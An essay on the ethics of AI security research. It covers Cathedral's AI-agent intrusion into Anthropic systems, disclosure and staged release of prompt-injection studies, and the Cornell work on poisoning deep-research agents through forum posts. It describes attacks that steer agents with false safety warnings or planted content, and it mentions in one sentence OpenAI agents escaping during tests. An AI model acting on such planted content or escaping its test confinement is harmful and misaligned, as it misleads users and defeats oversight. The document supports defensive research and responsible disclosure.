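Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating what the findings mean for national security, breaking the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it did. The last charge is the most serious, because a company has to know what an intruder touched before it can tell the people affected. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, quotes Anthropic as saying its monitoring flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic shut off access the same day. If monitoring caught only some of the activity, Anthropic may need Cathedral's logs to reconstruct the rest.

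Cathedral and Anthropic each have an interest in their own account of the intrusion. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, so a dramatic intrusion is good advertising, while Anthropic would like it to look small. According to Yildirim, one of Cathedral's founders, Gavin Kliger, was also involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's request. He thought the researchers had found a major problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, 凤凰网 reports. His opinion supports the importance of the flaws, but it doesn't show that the agents had to read salary details to prove the flaws existed.

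Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, notes that nobody has independently verified either account and that Cathedral's report is still a draft. A complete timestamped log would settle most of the dispute, and the two companies could give it to an outside reviewer without making salary data public.

After the test, both sides did some things well. Cathedral told the suppliers of the affected software and has not named them publicly. Anthropic disabled the software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it.

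### Cleaning up and telling people

When testing ends, the researchers should first save a record of what they did, including every address, account and time. They need it to find what to remove, and the people affected need it to check for damage. Then the researchers can take down pages, cancel bookings, close test accounts and disable any keys they created. A search for the marker a month later may turn up copies they missed.

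Private data is harder to handle because the owner may need to know exactly which records the researchers saw, but the researchers shouldn't keep copies. If they only viewed a record, they can note where it was and when they opened it. If they already have a copy, they should encrypt it, tell the owner that day, and delete it once the owner agrees.

The first message to the people affected can be short, covering what happened, when, what the test touched, which passwords to change and whom to call. Finding the right person can take longer than writing the message. According to The State of AI, Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the three organisations involved in its July incidents when it published its account. If a site's owner does not answer, a researcher can try its hosting company or the national computer emergency team.

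A study that stopped because of harm may restart only after the researchers have changed whatever caused the harm. Anthropic halted its tests on 23 July, and *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reported on 1 September that they had restarted under new rules. OpenAI restarted after two days, which left little time to find out how its agents had escaped, though a longer pause does not guarantee a better fix.

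### Disclosure and staged release

In coordinated disclosure, researchers agree on a publication date with those who can fix the flaw. Zendel and colleagues describe a fairly thorough version in the ethics statement of their November 2026 study, which showed that false safety warnings in reviews can steer AI agents away from legitimate businesses. Before releasing any materials, they notified the providers of all six models they had tested, the vendors of four browser agents, and the vendors of two prompt-injection detectors.

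Each notice included a defence, an instruction for the agent to find independent support for a warning before it rules out a business on safety grounds. A company that learns of a problem and a possible remedy in the same email has less reason to delay. Each notice also started a 90-day embargo, which the researchers extend if a fix is under way.

The extension is reasonable for a company that is making progress, but the statement sets no upper limit, so a company that wants to avoid exposure could keep a fix "under way" for years. Researchers can prevent this by setting a final deadline, such as 180 days, in their first email. They can also shorten the embargo when attackers are already using the flaw, since secrecy then mainly keeps the victims uninformed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days for a fix but only seven in such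 cases.

Stopping rules for AI attack studies also need an end date, because the flaw may never be fully fixed. A software company can close a hole with an update, but after an AI provider makes a jailbreak less effective, somebody may find a new wording that works.

Researchers can release their material in stages. Zendel and colleagues include the full defence in their paper, so that nobody has to wait for it, and one sample review for each of their three kinds of attack. They will share the complete templates, attack texts and test pages after the embargo, only on request and for research use.

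Withholding the full set of false reviews probably protects the public less than withholding a software exploit would, because anyone who has read three convincing examples can write another. A tested collection would still save a spammer some work, so withholding it is worthwhile. But someone has to handle requests for the set for years, and those requests go to one researcher's personal email address.

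Other studies have made different choices about what to share. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* publicly released cleaned-up model answers and the grades for each one, which lets outsiders check the scoring without seeing the attack documents. The Cornell paper *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* included attack prompts and raw outputs in its material for reviewers. Its payloads only praised invented businesses, so less needed to be withheld.

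The researcher in the Leeds jailbreak case could send the provider her working prompts on the day she stops. When the embargo ends, she would publish the number of attempts, the success rate and a general description. She would give the prompts themselves only to researchers who ask. Apart from her, only someone checking her grades needs the five abusive messages.

### After the Cornell draft became public

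Publishing a study can affect people who were not involved in the experiment. The Cornell team changed nothing on the live web, but an early draft of its paper attracted press coverage. Several online communities, including a Reddit forum about medical supplements, then reported that people were posting malicious content to manipulate AI answers, and changed how they moderated posts.

The order of events does not prove that the publicity prompted the attacks. According to the Cornell paper, moderators acknowledged that bad actors were "already attempting these attacks". The attacks may have begun before the publicity, and the moderators may have learned from the draft what to look for. Or some attackers may have got the idea from the coverage while others had already been attacking for months.

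The dates of the comments would help show whether the draft led to them. Suppose the moderators found 40 suspicious comments. If 35 were older than the draft, the draft could not have caused most of the problem. Finding 35 newer ones would suggest that the draft contributed but would not prove it, because commercial manipulation of AI answers was growing anyway and newly alerted moderators may check recent comments more carefully. Comparing the forum with similar ones that the coverage did not mention would give better evidence.

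The reports led the Cornell researchers to run their test of 460 supplement questions. Real attackers were apparently posting on the forums by then, but the researchers used only a simulation. The altered text reached the agent in 99 runs, and nearly half of those produced a report naming the invented compound. The researchers got a rough measure of the danger without adding to the moderators' work.

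The paper defends publication by arguing that this kind of manipulation was already happening and that people need to understand it to defend against it. That is a good reason to publish, and the changes in moderation suggest that publicity helped some of the forums. Still, the need to publish doesn't justify letting moderators learn about the problem from the press, and the paper's ethics section describes no advance warning to the forums.

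The researchers knew which forum pages their agents retrieved most often, so they could have written to the moderators of those pages a week before releasing the draft. The moderators could have searched for planted comments that week, and any they found would have predated the publicity.
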